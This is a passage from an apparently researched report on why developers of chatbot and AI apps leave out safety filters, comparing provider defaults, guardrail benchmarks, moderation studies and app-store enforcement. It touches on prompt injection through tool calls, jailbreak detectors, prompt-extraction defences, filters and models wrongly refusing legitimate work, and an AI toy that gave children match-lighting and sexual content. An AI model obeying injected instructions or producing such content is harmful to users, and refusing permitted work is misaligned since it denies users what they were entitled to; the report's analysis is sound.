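Much of this pattern predates chatbots built on foundation model APIs. For *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant*, Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 voice app developers, half professionals and half hobbyists, and analysed 27 of the interviews. Developers often considered security the platform's job because Amazon hosted their software. One kept everything in Amazon's cloud and said, "I don't have to worry as much about security". But securing Amazon's servers doesn't fix mistakes in a developer's own code.

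These developers also avoided writing their own privacy policies, and some copied them from elsewhere. None said they worried about the consequences of an inadequate policy. An earlier study that Seymour and colleagues cite found 1,500 Alexa apps that shared a privacy policy with another app.

*I have no idea how to make it safer* (Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2025) is a study of browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser. It is more informative about behaviour because it involved watching developers work. The researchers interviewed 21 developers and gave 17 of them programming tasks, without saying in advance that the study was about security.

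One task was to show Amazon's prices inside a fictional online shop's page. A security header, an instruction that a website sends to the browser, prevented Amazon's page from appearing there. The header protects against clickjacking, in which an attacker tricks people into clicking on a page they can't properly see. Nine of the 17 developers removed the header, three tried to change it to allow a named site, and five did not finish.

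The same developers did much better on the other task, saving a customer's address. Fourteen chose storage that websites and other extensions cannot read. But two of them had planned to use a less private method until a web search led them to the official documentation for the better one. Agarwal and colleagues also describe a developer whose AI coding tool supplied the private method automatically. A safe result can therefore depend on which solution a developer finds first, even if the developer isn't thinking about safety.

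Applications built on foundation model APIs add two new problems. Prompt injection has no complete fix that developers can copy from documentation. The model also refuses many harmful requests by itself, so developers have more reason than before to think that the provider has handled safety.

### Ignorance of the risk

Ignorance could explain why many developers do nothing about prompt injection. But it is a poor explanation for missing content filters, because the developers in China knew about harmful answers and often discussed them.

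Ignorance is also a better explanation for why flaws appear than for why they remain after developers are told about them. Three months after Gao and colleagues reported exposed keys and open servers to the makers of iPhone apps, most had not clearly fixed them. Some developers may never have read the message, and others may not have known how to fix the problem. But the maker of the second most popular website plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study knew about the forged-message flaw and kept it because some customers' setups depended on the feature.

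### Belief that the provider has covered it

Ten of the 28 developers in China placed part of the responsibility on others, such as platforms or users. One described anything on a platform or cloud service as "their problems and responsibilities". Six said they had not added controls on their own servers because they assumed that reputable services were secure by default. This is the most direct evidence in the interviews that a developer's belief led to a missing safeguard.

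Most of them had not checked the assumption. Twenty-one rarely read formal documents, such as privacy policies, before connecting an outside service. One explained that reading them would make no difference because the product needed the service anyway.

Tests of products fit this explanation. Ibrahim and colleagues found a separate moderation model in only eight of 181 Android apps, and the apps usually relied on the provider's built-in moderation. A developer who tries a few dangerous questions and gets refusals might reasonably conclude that a filter is unnecessary. That conclusion is at least partly right for harmful content but wrong for security problems the provider cannot detect, such as a server that accepts requests from strangers or a tool that shows one customer another's order.

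Some developers may also use the provider's role to justify a decision they made for other reasons. One developer in China said that platforms should inform people about risks, but that the developer was ultimately responsible. Nine said they would deal with security and privacy later, when the product had grown or faced a concrete threat, so they know that some of this work is theirs.

### Lack of skill, staff and tools

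The developers in China said they wrote their own protections partly because, without training, they often didn't know that specialised tools existed. Only one had heard of software for generating privacy policies. They asked for tools that were easy to add to a product, such as automatic detection and encryption of sensitive data.

Tools for working with prompts also have gaps. *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 things that developers need to know when they change a prompt inside an application, based on interviews with 16 developers, observation of eight and a survey of 50. The study compared the list with 72 tools and found 16 needs that no tool addressed, including four of the most important. Even where tools could help, most developers did the work by hand. The study shows that developers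 lack good ways to check a prompt's effects, but because it covers prompts in general, it doesn't show how often this causes a safety problem.

Developers have an obvious motive to make payment limits work, because they lose money when users get around them. In the Android study, 115 apps had payment limits, and the researchers got around them in 95. Many of these developers evidently didn't know how to restrict use securely, or didn't take enough care. Lack of concern about users can't explain these failures, since the developers' own money was at stake.

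AI coding tools may not add the safeguards that developers leave out. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) concludes that models tend to put working code ahead of secure code. To get more secure code, developers have to specify the protections they want, even basic ones such as storing passwords in scrambled form. But a developer who doesn't know that a server needs an access check won't ask for one. The paper also notes that people use these tools to save time, which conflicts with expecting them to check the code carefully.

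Staff shortages may also be a cause. Among the four companion apps that answered Australia's regulator, the two without dedicated safety staff had larger gaps in some of their checks. Four companies are too few to separate the effect of staffing from the effects of money, size and public attention.

### Cost, delay and wrongly blocked messages

Nine of the developers in China said they lacked time, money or computing power. Cost alone can't explain why an application lacks a basic filter, because OpenAI offers its moderation service free to developers who use its API. But the developer still has to connect the service and decide what happens to a flagged message. Using a full language model as the filter costs more, because the developer pays for another model call for every message checked.

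*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* compares the delays and mistakes of different filters, using models from early 2025 or earlier. The researchers ran each filter on five datasets that test it against attacks and five that test whether it leaves harmless requests alone. The table shows each filter's lowest and highest F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

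| Filter | Attack collections | Harmless-use collections | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 0.43–0.84 | 0.86–1.00 | 0.3 seconds |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.01–0.82 | 0.81–1.00 | 0.07 seconds |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.79–0.99 | 0.11–0.98 | 0.2 seconds |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.84–1.00 | 0.86–0.99 | 0.05 seconds |
| GPT-4o, simple instructions | 0.46–0.94 | 0.87–1.00 | 1 second |
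| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.77–0.99 | 0.81–1.00 | 8 seconds |

The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, whose filter was the fastest of the provider services and scored well throughout. It got a perfect score on a set of long attacks that the researchers compiled themselves. The ranking therefore deserves less trust than the general finding that filters differ greatly in speed and in the mistakes they make. The paper argues that no filter can be best at safety, usefulness and convenience at once, but if Enkrypt's results are accurate, the compromise can be fairly small.

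Delay is a good reason to avoid the slowest filters but a weak reason to leave filters out entirely. A filter that adds 0.3 seconds is unlikely to bother someone already waiting for a chatbot's reply. One that adds eight seconds would be a serious problem, especially in a voice toy, and checking both the question and the answer could double that delay.

Wrongly blocked messages can be a bigger problem. Amazon's filter scored only 0.112 on a collection of popular prompts, many of which ask a chatbot to play a role. If all the prompts were harmless, the score equals 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share the filter let through, so p is about 0.06 and the filter blocked about 94% of them. Many jailbreaks also tell the model to play a role, which may be why the filter mistook these prompts for jailbreaks. A filter that made this mistake so often would make a companion app almost unusable.

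Azure's filter had the opposite weakness. It scored 0.99 or higher on four of the five collections of harmless uses but only 0.01 on one of the attack collections. A developer who judged it by users' complaints might think it worked perfectly, because users complain when a filter blocks a reasonable question but rarely when it misses an attack.

Some developers say they left out a check because it could wrongly block messages. Chai told the Australian regulator that rating the emotional tone of messages was unsuitable for fiction. But the main obstacles reported in the interviews in China do not include this fear. Developers who rely on the provider and have never installed a filter may not have encountered the problem.

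Fear of losing users can also discourage safeguards that add a step, such as a login. One professional voice-app developer said it was hard to get more than 1% of users to link an account. Asking for personal data put people off, so collecting less of it was often good for business as well as privacy. By contrast, a login check in a chatbot improves security but may drive users away.

### No penalty for omission

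Eleven of the developers in China said their products received little or no legal or regulatory checking, largely because they shared them outside the main app stores. Like the voice-app developers who copied privacy policies, they had little reason to expect trouble. Some wanted stricter rules for both platforms and independent developers like themselves.

Creators work harder on protection when they have something to lose. In Ma and colleagues' interviews, one creator with more than 200 GPTs had added several sentences to each to stop users from extracting his instructions. If someone asked how a GPT was made, it was supposed to mock them for not being creative enough to build their own. Another creator turned off a GPT's ability to run code to protect his specialist knowledge. Yang and colleagues found secrecy instructions in about half of the apps that leaked their system prompts.

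Developers of the Android apps seem to have had the same priorities, since payment limits were far more common than moderation models, although the researchers may have missed some moderation on developers' servers. Payment limits are also part of how an app earns money, so they would naturally be common. But together with the interviews, the figures suggest that developers are more likely to add a safeguard when they themselves would suffer from leaving it out.

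That incentive is not always enough. Exposed API keys are common, even though developers pay when a stranger uses one. Developers may not think about the cost until the bill arrives, and some owners neglect even visible problems, such as a shop chatbot that stopped working because its account ran out of credit.

### Products that sell the absence of limits

Some developers leave safeguards out deliberately because their product is meant to do what safeguards would block. The custom GPTs in Shen and colleagues' study that openly advertised a forbidden purpose are clear examples. Better tools or training would not persuade their builders to add a filter.

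These made up only 0.27% of the GPTs in that study, so deliberate rule-breaking probably can't explain most of the missing safeguards. However, the figure leaves out builders who hid their purpose and apps outside OpenAI's store. Interviews are unlikely to settle the question, because people who sell forbidden content have little reason to discuss it with researchers.

It is hard to tell from a missing filter why a companion app's developer left it out. Chub AI, for example, did not check its models' replies for pornography. An outside tester who received explicit content could not tell whether the company wanted to offer it, trusted the model too much or lacked the staff to prevent it. A company can offer romance and role-play and still use filters, since Character.AI offers both and reported checking the messages to and replies from every relevant model.

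## What do providers switch on by default, and does it change what developers do?

Providers' defaults differ greatly. Microsoft's Azure service filters hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm unless Microsoft lets a customer turn the filters off. Google leaves similar filters off for its newer Gemini models, and OpenAI and Amazon supply them only to developers who ask. Anthropic always runs its own classifiers and offers more filters on request. No published study appears to have measured whether these defaults change what developers build. Evidence from website plugins and other software suggests that developers often keep defaults that cause no trouble and remove those that break their product.

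### Five providers compared

The table covers filters that are separate from the model, so it leaves out refusals the model learned in training. Providers change these settings often, and each row gives the date of the documentation it is based on.

| Provider | On by default | Developer must add | Who can turn the default off | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Risk classifiers; scans of uploaded images for child abuse | Moderation scores | Nobody, though some life science users can apply for less restricted access | Logs kept for up to 30 days; exemption needs approval |
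| Google, Gemini API (October 2026) | Blocks on core harms, such as endangering children | Filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and jailbreaks | Nobody | Not stated in the safety settings |
| Microsoft, Azure (May and June 2026) | Filters for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, jailbreaks and copyrighted material | Checks on an agent's tool calls | Approved customers | Analysis for abuse; some customers can apply to change it |
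| Amazon, Bedrock (September and October 2026) | Detection of child abuse images | Bedrock Guardrails | No opt-out stated | Automated abuse detection; data storage depends on the model |
| Anthropic (June and November 2026) | Real-time classifiers | Additional safety filters | Nobody | Automated monitoring; at least 30 days' storage for the strongest models |

Azure has the broadest filters on by default. Microsoft checks both the user's prompt and the model's reply, and blocks text of medium severity or worse in the four harm categories. For image generators, the threshold is low severity. Any customer can change the thresholds, but turning a filter off requires approval. As of June 2026, Microsoft accepted requests only from customers who had a Microsoft account team or belonged to an eligible programme. A small developer can therefore loosen these filters but usually can't remove them.

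A developer could also loosen the filters by accident. In its overview of Azure's filters, Microsoft describes "Low" as the least restrictive setting, although it flags content of low severity and above, and "High" as the most restrictive, although it flags only the most severe content. These descriptions are reversed, so a developer who relied on them and chose "High" for a children's app would get the weakest filter.

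Azure's defaults also cover conversations better than tool calls. An agent uses its model's filters until the developer gives it its own set, which completely replaces the model's. If the new set checks for violence only in the user's message and the final reply, nothing checks what the agent sends to a tool or gets back from it. An attacker who plants instructions in outside content would rely on that route.

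By contrast, Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable filters that are all off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Any developer can turn them on for each request. Google justifies leaving them off by citing "the model's inherent safety". Its always-on protections cover a narrower range of severe harms. As of June 2026, its *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as examples.

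When developers turn on Google's filters, the filters estimate how likely a text is to be unsafe, not how bad the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", even though many people would find the second sentence worse. A threshold that blocks the first could therefore let the second through.

OpenAI's moderation scores don't block anything by themselves, and acting on them takes extra work. Many chatbots display a reply as the model writes it, but OpenAI supplies the scores only when the reply is finished, so a developer who wants to block bad replies has to hold each one back until then. The software also needs a rule for what to do when the check fails and returns an error.

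OpenAI runs some checks by default. It may delay a reply to a suspicious user while it runs further checks, and it can block that user if the developer has supplied a safety identifier. At present, it may restrict individual users for risky biology or chemistry activity. This could stop someone seeking help with a pathogen, but it does little for a teenager who tells a companion app about self-harm.

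On Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from several companies, developers have to create a guardrail and, for an ordinary model call, specify it in the request. A guardrail combines content filters, banned topics, word lists and filters for sensitive information. If a developer includes it in the main chat but forgets to add it to a feature that summarises messages, that feature has no filter.

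Larger organisations can now prevent this mistake. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) introduced a policy that applies one guardrail to every model call from all of an organisation's accounts. Teams can add stricter rules, which Bedrock enforces alongside the shared guardrail. Security staff can thus make an optional filter the default for their company's developers, but someone building an app alone has no security staff to do this.

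Anthropic's classifiers can stop a reply while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, as of November 2026, describes them as "always on" and dates them to the Claude 4 models. Developers still have to handle the interruption. The refusal arrives as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. The developer must also remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or the user's later messages will be refused too.

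Anthropic's other filters are optional. Its June 2026 guidance, *API Safeguards Tools*, describes free real-time filters for harmful prompts, but developers have to contact the company to have them enabled. The same guidance suggests that developers require accounts, give each user an ID and suspend repeat offenders. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* is firmer and makes developers responsible for appropriate safeguards against child exploitation, whatever the size of their product.

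### Monitoring and stored conversations

Filters check each request separately, but some misuse is visible only across many requests. Providers therefore keep some of their models' inputs and outputs, and developers have much less control over this retention than over filters.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI scans uploaded images and keeps any that may show child sexual abuse so that a person can review them.

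Anthropic requires prompts and replies to be stored for most customers of its strongest models. In November 2026, its *Covered Models* listed six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and set a minimum storage period of 30 days. Some eligible customers have a temporary exemption for their internal applications, but it applies only to storage, so the real-time classifiers still check their traffic.

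Storage can also depend on where a developer accesses the model. As of October 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for keeping all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days. For most OpenAI models, Bedrock keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags. Amazon holds this data itself and doesn't share it with the company that made the model.

Microsoft analyses prompts and replies on Azure for harmful content and signs of abuse, and lets managed customers apply to change this. In July 2025, Microsoft acknowledged that an exemption may make detection less accurate because no person reviews the text.

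Businesses that handle medical or financial records may be unable to accept such storage, and the providers compete for these customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's 30-day rule with a system that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software looks for patterns across conversations and sends OpenAI only a limited signal, such as the type of risk. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers who meet extra technical requirements. Anthropic is introducing a similar arrangement.

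### The same statements through an API and a website

ChatGPT and the Gemini website are the providers' own applications, so comparing them with the APIs gives a rough idea of what providers add when they build the app themselves. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and concluded that the websites moderate more heavily. Its evidence points in that direction, but how strongly depends on who judged the answers.

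The researchers wrote 100 sensitive statements, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other subjects such as drugs and violence. The statements ranged from a question about Tiananmen Square to a request for help killing a country's leader. During one week in October 2025, they sent each statement to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash through both the API and the website, and collected 400 answers.

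The researchers then paired each website answer with the API's answer to the same statement. Two of them judged the pairs together, and GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them separately. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs for each product had one answer more moderated than the other. In the remaining pairs, the judge found both answers equally moderated or neither moderated.

| Judge | Gemini: website more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: website more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
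|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

The paper's abstract misdescribes GPT-4o's figures when it says website responses "are moderated 18% of the time". The 18% is the share of pairs in which the website's answer was the more moderated of the two. GPT-4o counted 84% of Gemini's website answers and 74% of ChatGPT's as moderated, compared with 75% and 69% of their API answers.

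All three judges leaned the same way, but only Claude Haiku found a large difference. The researchers themselves saw a difference in only 10 of the Gemini pairs, which split 6 to 4, and 4 of the ChatGPT pairs, which split 3 to 1. Both splits could easily be chance. GPT-4o's clearest result was 18 to 9, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

The judges also disagreed about what counts as moderation. The language models' agreement with the researchers on moderation was between 0.04 and 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the sharpest disagreements were over answers that gave real information along with a warning. One judge might consider such an answer censored, while another might consider it careful.

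A fourth method makes the result even less clear. The researchers ran a classifier on each answer separately, and it labelled 82% of website answers as moderated but only 58% of API answers. The gap comes entirely from ChatGPT, where the figures were 86% and 26%. For Gemini, the classifier labelled fewer website answers (78%) than API answers (89%) as moderated.

Filters may not have caused the differences that do exist between website and API answers. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API, so the two routes evidently differed in more than moderation. Lipphardt and colleagues also sent their introductory instruction as a system prompt through the API but had to type it into the chat box on the websites. They acknowledge that they can't tell from outside whether a deliberate policy caused the differences.

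A developer who tries a few dangerous questions on ChatGPT's website and gets refusals can't assume that an app using the API will refuse them too. The study didn't test any apps and gave the API only a one-line system prompt, so it shows what a developer starts with rather than what users of a finished product would see.

### Four ways a default can protect people

The simplest way a default can work is to protect the users of developers who do nothing, as Azure's filters do. Azure checks prompts and replies even if the developer has never heard of content filtering and writes no safety code. Developers also need approval to turn the filters off, which stops them from doing so on impulse. But the protection depends on how well the filter works, and Azure's did very badly on one of the attack collections in Enkrypt AI's comparison.

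A default can also block a risky practice while letting the developer deliberately override it. OpenAI's software kit for JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, will not run in a browser by default, because any visitor could find the developer's secret key there. GitHub's *chore(docs): update browser support information* (2024) describes how to override this by switching on a setting called "dangerouslyAllowBrowser". The name at least warns the developer who types it, and a colleague reviewing the code can spot it.

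This protection doesn't cover developers who call the API without the kit, and it doesn't cover phone apps because the check is for web browsers. Gao and colleagues still found readable OpenAI keys in iPhone apps more than a year after that update.

Some defaults remove the chance to make a mistake. Website plugins that keep the conversation history in the visitor's browser risk letting visitors forge it, but OpenAI can store the history instead. Its main interface for generating replies stores them for at least 30 days by default, and another keeps whole conversations until the developer deletes them. The website's server then needs to send only the newest message and a reference to the stored conversation. This leaves the visitor no history to alter, though the server must still check that the conversation belongs to that visitor.

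Zero data retention conflicts with another safeguard, OpenAI's storage of conversation history. Under zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't store replies in its main interface, even if the developer's software is set to request it. A developer who chooses this option for privacy has to manage the history again, and can make the same mistake as the plugin makers.

The weakest kind of default is a required declaration, which does little unless somebody checks whether it is true. OpenAI, for example, required a privacy-policy link for GPT Actions. Such a rule can make builders think about data, and it gives users something to read, but any working link satisfies it. In Carrillo and colleagues' study, only 15% of the GPTs had a policy that fully disclosed the data they could send.

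### What happens when a default changes

The best evidence would come from measuring apps before and after a provider changed a default. Google and Microsoft have both made such changes, in opposite directions, that researchers could have studied this way.

In July 2024, Google by default blocked content with a medium or high probability of harm in every adjustable category. By November 2025, it had changed the default to "Block none" in nearly all categories for its newer stable models, while other models kept the old setting. By October 2026, the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models was "Off".

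As of November 2024, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* described jailbreak detection as optional and off by default. By February 2025, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* described it as optional and on by default. Customers could override either default, so comparing the share who had detection running before and after the change would show how much the default mattered. Microsoft could calculate this from its own records, but no such figures appear to be public.

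Google's change would be harder to interpret, because the looser default arrived with newer models. If apps built on those models changed how often they gave harmful answers, the cause could be the missing filter, the models' training or both. A researcher would need to run the same model with the filters on and off, and find out how many developers had chosen each setting. Public code could help with the second step, but no study seems to have counted how often developers lower or raise Gemini's filters.

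pyVideoTrans, a program that translates videos, sets Gemini's filters to the most lenient level. This is understandable, because a translator has to translate what people said. The program's documentation warns users that Gemini may still block some material. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

### Indirect evidence from plugins and other software

Kaya and colleagues' plugin study provides the closest evidence that defaults stay in place. Most of the shops' system prompts were templates with few or no changes, so a better template could protect thousands of sites whose owners never think about safeguards.

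Fixing the most popular plugin supports this, because the fix protected about half of the affected websites without any shop owner having to understand the flaw. Warning thousands of shop owners would probably have protected far fewer sites, although this wasn't a controlled experiment.

Poor defaults also persist. Some LiteLLM gateways still accepted the example administrator key. Most owners had avoided this mistake, but one gateway using the copied key is enough to expose a company's model keys.

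Fewer developers use optional safeguards than default ones. Ibrahim and colleagues detected a separate moderation model in few of the Android apps they examined. Many more of these apps would presumably have had a filter if OpenAI's free moderation service had been on by default and had blocked messages automatically. Nobody has tested this, and some developers might have switched the service off.

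Whether developers would remove a default safeguard probably depends on how much it gets in their way. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of browser extensions, a default security header protected people until it stopped developers from finishing a task, and then about half of the developers removed it.

These studies concern prompts, keys and browser settings, and none varied a model provider's filter. A fairly direct test is possible because some of the same OpenAI models are available through both OpenAI's own API, where the moderation scores are optional, and Azure, where the filters are on by default. Researchers could build identical simple apps on both, give them to developers to finish, and compare the results. Comparing existing apps would be less reliable, because businesses that choose Azure may already be more careful.

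### The case against strict defaults

A strict default applies to every customer, including those who must handle disturbing material for work. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* gives as examples police analysts reading threats, health workers processing notes about people in crisis, and moderators reviewing user reports. Safety mechanisms may refuse all three because they can't distinguish legitimate need from malicious intent. Some of these refusals come from the model's training, so removing a filter wouldn't always prevent them.

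Such customers can find it hard to get an exception. In one medical case on Microsoft Learn, where Azure customers ask for help, the filters had blocked phrases that clinicians needed. The customer was advised to request modified filters and supply a risk assessment, evidence of compliance with health privacy law, plans for encrypted storage, and details of access controls and audit logs. A two-person company with a useful medical app may not have the staff to prepare all this, as a hospital might, and Microsoft might not accept its application anyway.

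Filters set for general audiences may also block legitimate content in fiction and adult services. Google suggests that a developer writing video game dialogue may want to allow more dangerous content than usual. A romance app for adults or a sexual health service has good reason to discuss sex. OpenAI tries to reduce such errors by excluding sex education and wellness from its moderation category for sexual content.

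Filters can also block harmless content. OpenAI warns that its moderation service may flag a refusal that discusses harmful content. An app that blocked every flagged reply could therefore hide a message urging someone in distress to seek help. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to use Gemini as a judge in their study, but its API blocked every attempt to have it assess moderation on safety grounds, although the researchers only wanted it to compare answers.

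Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, as of March 2026, describes classifiers that target only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and acknowledges that they may sometimes block legitimate requests. Wrongly blocking a few chemistry questions may be acceptable to prevent harm on that scale, but the same error rate is harder to justify for a filter against rude language.

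False alarms can also make an app less safe, because developers may respond by removing more protection than they need to. On Microsoft's forum, someone's business or medical requests kept failing. Another user, Din (2026), advised them to turn off Azure's detection of jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection, calling these checks "notorious for over-triggering on legitimate requests". Following that advice would remove the app's protection against hostile instructions, even though an unrelated filter might be causing the failures. This is one person's advice, but it resembles what Agarwal and colleagues saw when developers deleted the security header.

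Developers who can't loosen a default may move to another model. Amazon's guidance comes close to recommending this. It tells customers to find models whose rules permit their work, test them on their own material and measure how often each one refuses. This is sensible for a hospital, but the same method would lead a careless developer to the model with the fewest safeguards. No figures show how many developers switch for this reason, but the option exists, since the companion app Chub AI used only community fine-tuned models.

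Providers can make developers less likely to switch to a model without classifiers by offering a fallback within their own service. Anthropic lets developers automatically send a refused request to another Claude model, which may answer it. If the second model has narrower filters because it is less capable of causing serious harm, it may answer harmless requests that were wrongly refused. Anthropic's classifiers still check the traffic.

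Another compromise is to let customers turn off a filter briefly for a particular task. Microsoft has added a switch to Copilot, its office assistant, that turns off the harmful content filter within a conversation, for instance to summarise offensive material. The filter is on by default, and employees get the switch only if their administrator allows it. Azure customers who need the filters off must apply to Microsoft and may not be eligible. A similar switch in the APIs could let a crisis service process a patient's notes without turning off the filter for everything else it runs.

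## What happens when stores, providers or regulators press developers?

Outside pressure can change an app quickly, but sometimes the developer responds by withdrawing it. After a consumer group's tests in November 2025, the toy maker FoloToy lost its access to OpenAI's models and took all its AI toys off sale. The companion app Chub AI blocked Australian users while the country's regulator was asking about child safety. App stores review apps before the public can install them, but reviewers see only the app, not the server where most of its safeguards belong.

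### What OpenAI checks before it lists a plugin

Developers now reach ChatGPT's users through plugins, the packages of instructions and connected apps that are replacing custom GPTs. A company can connect its server privately for a plugin that only its staff use, but OpenAI must approve any plugin in the public directory.

The developer first proves their identity and uploads the package. Software then checks the description, any skills and, if the plugin has an MCP server, the tools that the server offers. For a plugin with a server, OpenAI also asks for a video, a demonstration account with sample data, and eight test cases, according to *Upload and submit your plugin*. Five test requests the plugin should carry out, and three test requests it should refuse. In OpenAI's example, a plugin for searching notes should refuse to delete them all. Such tests could catch a serious mistake, but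 the developer writes them, so they won't cover dangers the developer hasn't thought of.

It is unclear how closely anyone examines each submission. In its *Remote MCP server review requirements*, OpenAI says only that it may scan submissions automatically or review them manually.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* address several faults that researchers had found in custom GPTs and MCP servers. Each tool must match its description and have correct labels for whether it only reads data and whether it can destroy anything. Tools may not request the whole conversation, and plugins may not collect passwords, API keys or protected health information. Developers must list each operation as a separate tool, so that no operation is hidden from the reviewer inside an all-purpose tool. Plugins must be suitable for users aged 13 to 17, which for now excludes adult companion plugins.

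OpenAI also seems stricter about privacy policies than it was with GPT Actions, when it accepted almost any working link. Its list of common reasons for rejecting a plugin now includes returning personal data that the developer's policy doesn't disclose.

Suppose the garden shop submits a plugin with a tool that looks up orders. The reviewer logs in to the demonstration account, asks about a sample order and gets the right answer. A month after approval, a programmer rewrites the server and accidentally removes the check that an order belongs to the person asking. The tool's name, description and inputs stay the same.

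OpenAI scans published servers daily and holds back new or changed tool definitions until they pass automated checks. But in this case the definition hasn't changed, so comparing it with OpenAI's stored copy would find nothing. OpenAI doesn't keep a copy of the server's software, and the developer's changes to that software take effect immediately.

### What Apple and Google can see

Apple's reviewers also see an app as its users do. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, as of April 2026, experts review every app, and developers must supply a login and keep their servers running during the review. If an app offers chatbots that run outside the app, the developer is responsible for them. Such an app must have a way to filter objectionable material, a way for users to report it, and the ability to block abusive users.

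Google has similar rules for its Play store. As of April 2026, its *AI-Generated Content* policy required developers to prevent prohibited content and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. The policy's example is a chatbot that is central to an app, so it is less clear whether the policy would cover the garden shop's app if the chatbot were a minor extra. Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* makes developers responsible for what their apps generate and recommends building in content safeguards.

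A reviewer can easily see whether an app has a report button, but needs many test messages to check whether its filter works. Even then, any refusals may come from the underlying model rather than the app's filter.

Apple's rule on sharing personal data with outside AI companies is easier to check, because a reviewer can look for the disclosure and permission request on the screen. 9to5Mac reports that apps must disclose the sharing and get explicit permission first. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer describes repeated rejections under this rule. Apple said the app did not clearly explain what data it sent, name the recipient and ask permission.

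Faults that don't show on the screen are more likely to pass store review. Gao and colleagues found exposed keys and open servers in iPhone apps that all came from Apple's App Store.

Age ratings depend on what developers declare. Since 16 November 2026, Apple has asked them whether an app includes a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. A developer who answers yes gets a minimum rating of 18+, according to Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. All apps need a declaration by 12 January 2027. But a rating keeps children out only if somebody checks their age, and in mid-2025 Apple's age checks applied only when parental controls were on, as eSafety noted in its report on companion apps.

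### Apps that change after approval

Some developers show reviewers a different app from the one users get. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a WIRED investigation of a network of more than 400 connected domains and apps. Many posed as everyday services such as language lessons, but under certain conditions they let users turn photographs of people into explicit images and videos.

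When someone downloaded one of these apps, it sent details such as the user's location and language to the server, and the reply determined whether the explicit version appeared. One trigger seems to have been an advertisement on Meta's platforms that led the user to the app, so a reviewer who opened the app normally would probably have seen only the language lessons. The network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week.

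Apple tightened its App Store rules in mid-October 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Apple updates App Store rules*). Developers must now proactively prevent nonconsensual intimate images, including those made with AI. Another new rule restates that an app may not misrepresent itself during review and change afterwards. But Apple had already banned pornographic apps and hidden features, so the main difficulty was finding the offenders. Tsai argues that Apple's review cannot stop apps from misrepresenting themselves and changing later.

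Apple reports that in 2025 it blocked over 150,000 apps with safety issues and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. These figures cover apps of every kind and don't show how many harmful ones got through.

An honest developer can also change an approved app without the store noticing. The system prompt, the filter and the choice of model can all be on the server, so a developer can replace them without submitting a new version.

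Stores therefore need ways to act after approval. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) quotes a June change to the rule on user-generated content. Apple asks the developer to remove any prohibited content it finds and provide a plan for complying better. Depending on the response, Apple may take the app off the store until the developer can show improvement. Serious or repeated violations can lead to immediate removal and expulsion from the developer programme.

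Removal stops new downloads but doesn't shut down the app's server, as two of the Android apps in Ibrahim and colleagues' study showed.

### How a provider cuts off a developer

A provider has more direct control, because an app that depends on its model stops answering when the provider rejects the app's API key. This affects existing users as well as new ones.

Enforcement often starts with automated detection. Under OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5, this could lead to a warning and then to loss of access. Detection works best when the messages themselves look dangerous and is harder when the danger depends on who is using the app. For example, instructions for lighting a match are harmless in a camping app but not in a toy for small children, and the provider may see the same text in both.

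Providers therefore also need reports from outsiders. OpenAI removed most of the custom GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported in 2024. OpenAI also reviews users' reports about plugins and may investigate a plugin's server and tools. It can remove a plugin at any time without notice. If the server or tools caused the removal, OpenAI tells the developer which checks failed. The developer can then fix the problem and resubmit the plugin, or appeal by email.

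### FoloToy and the Kumma bear

FoloToy, a company in Singapore, sold Kumma, a $99 teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025, the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told the group's testers how to find and light matches and discussed sex in detail.

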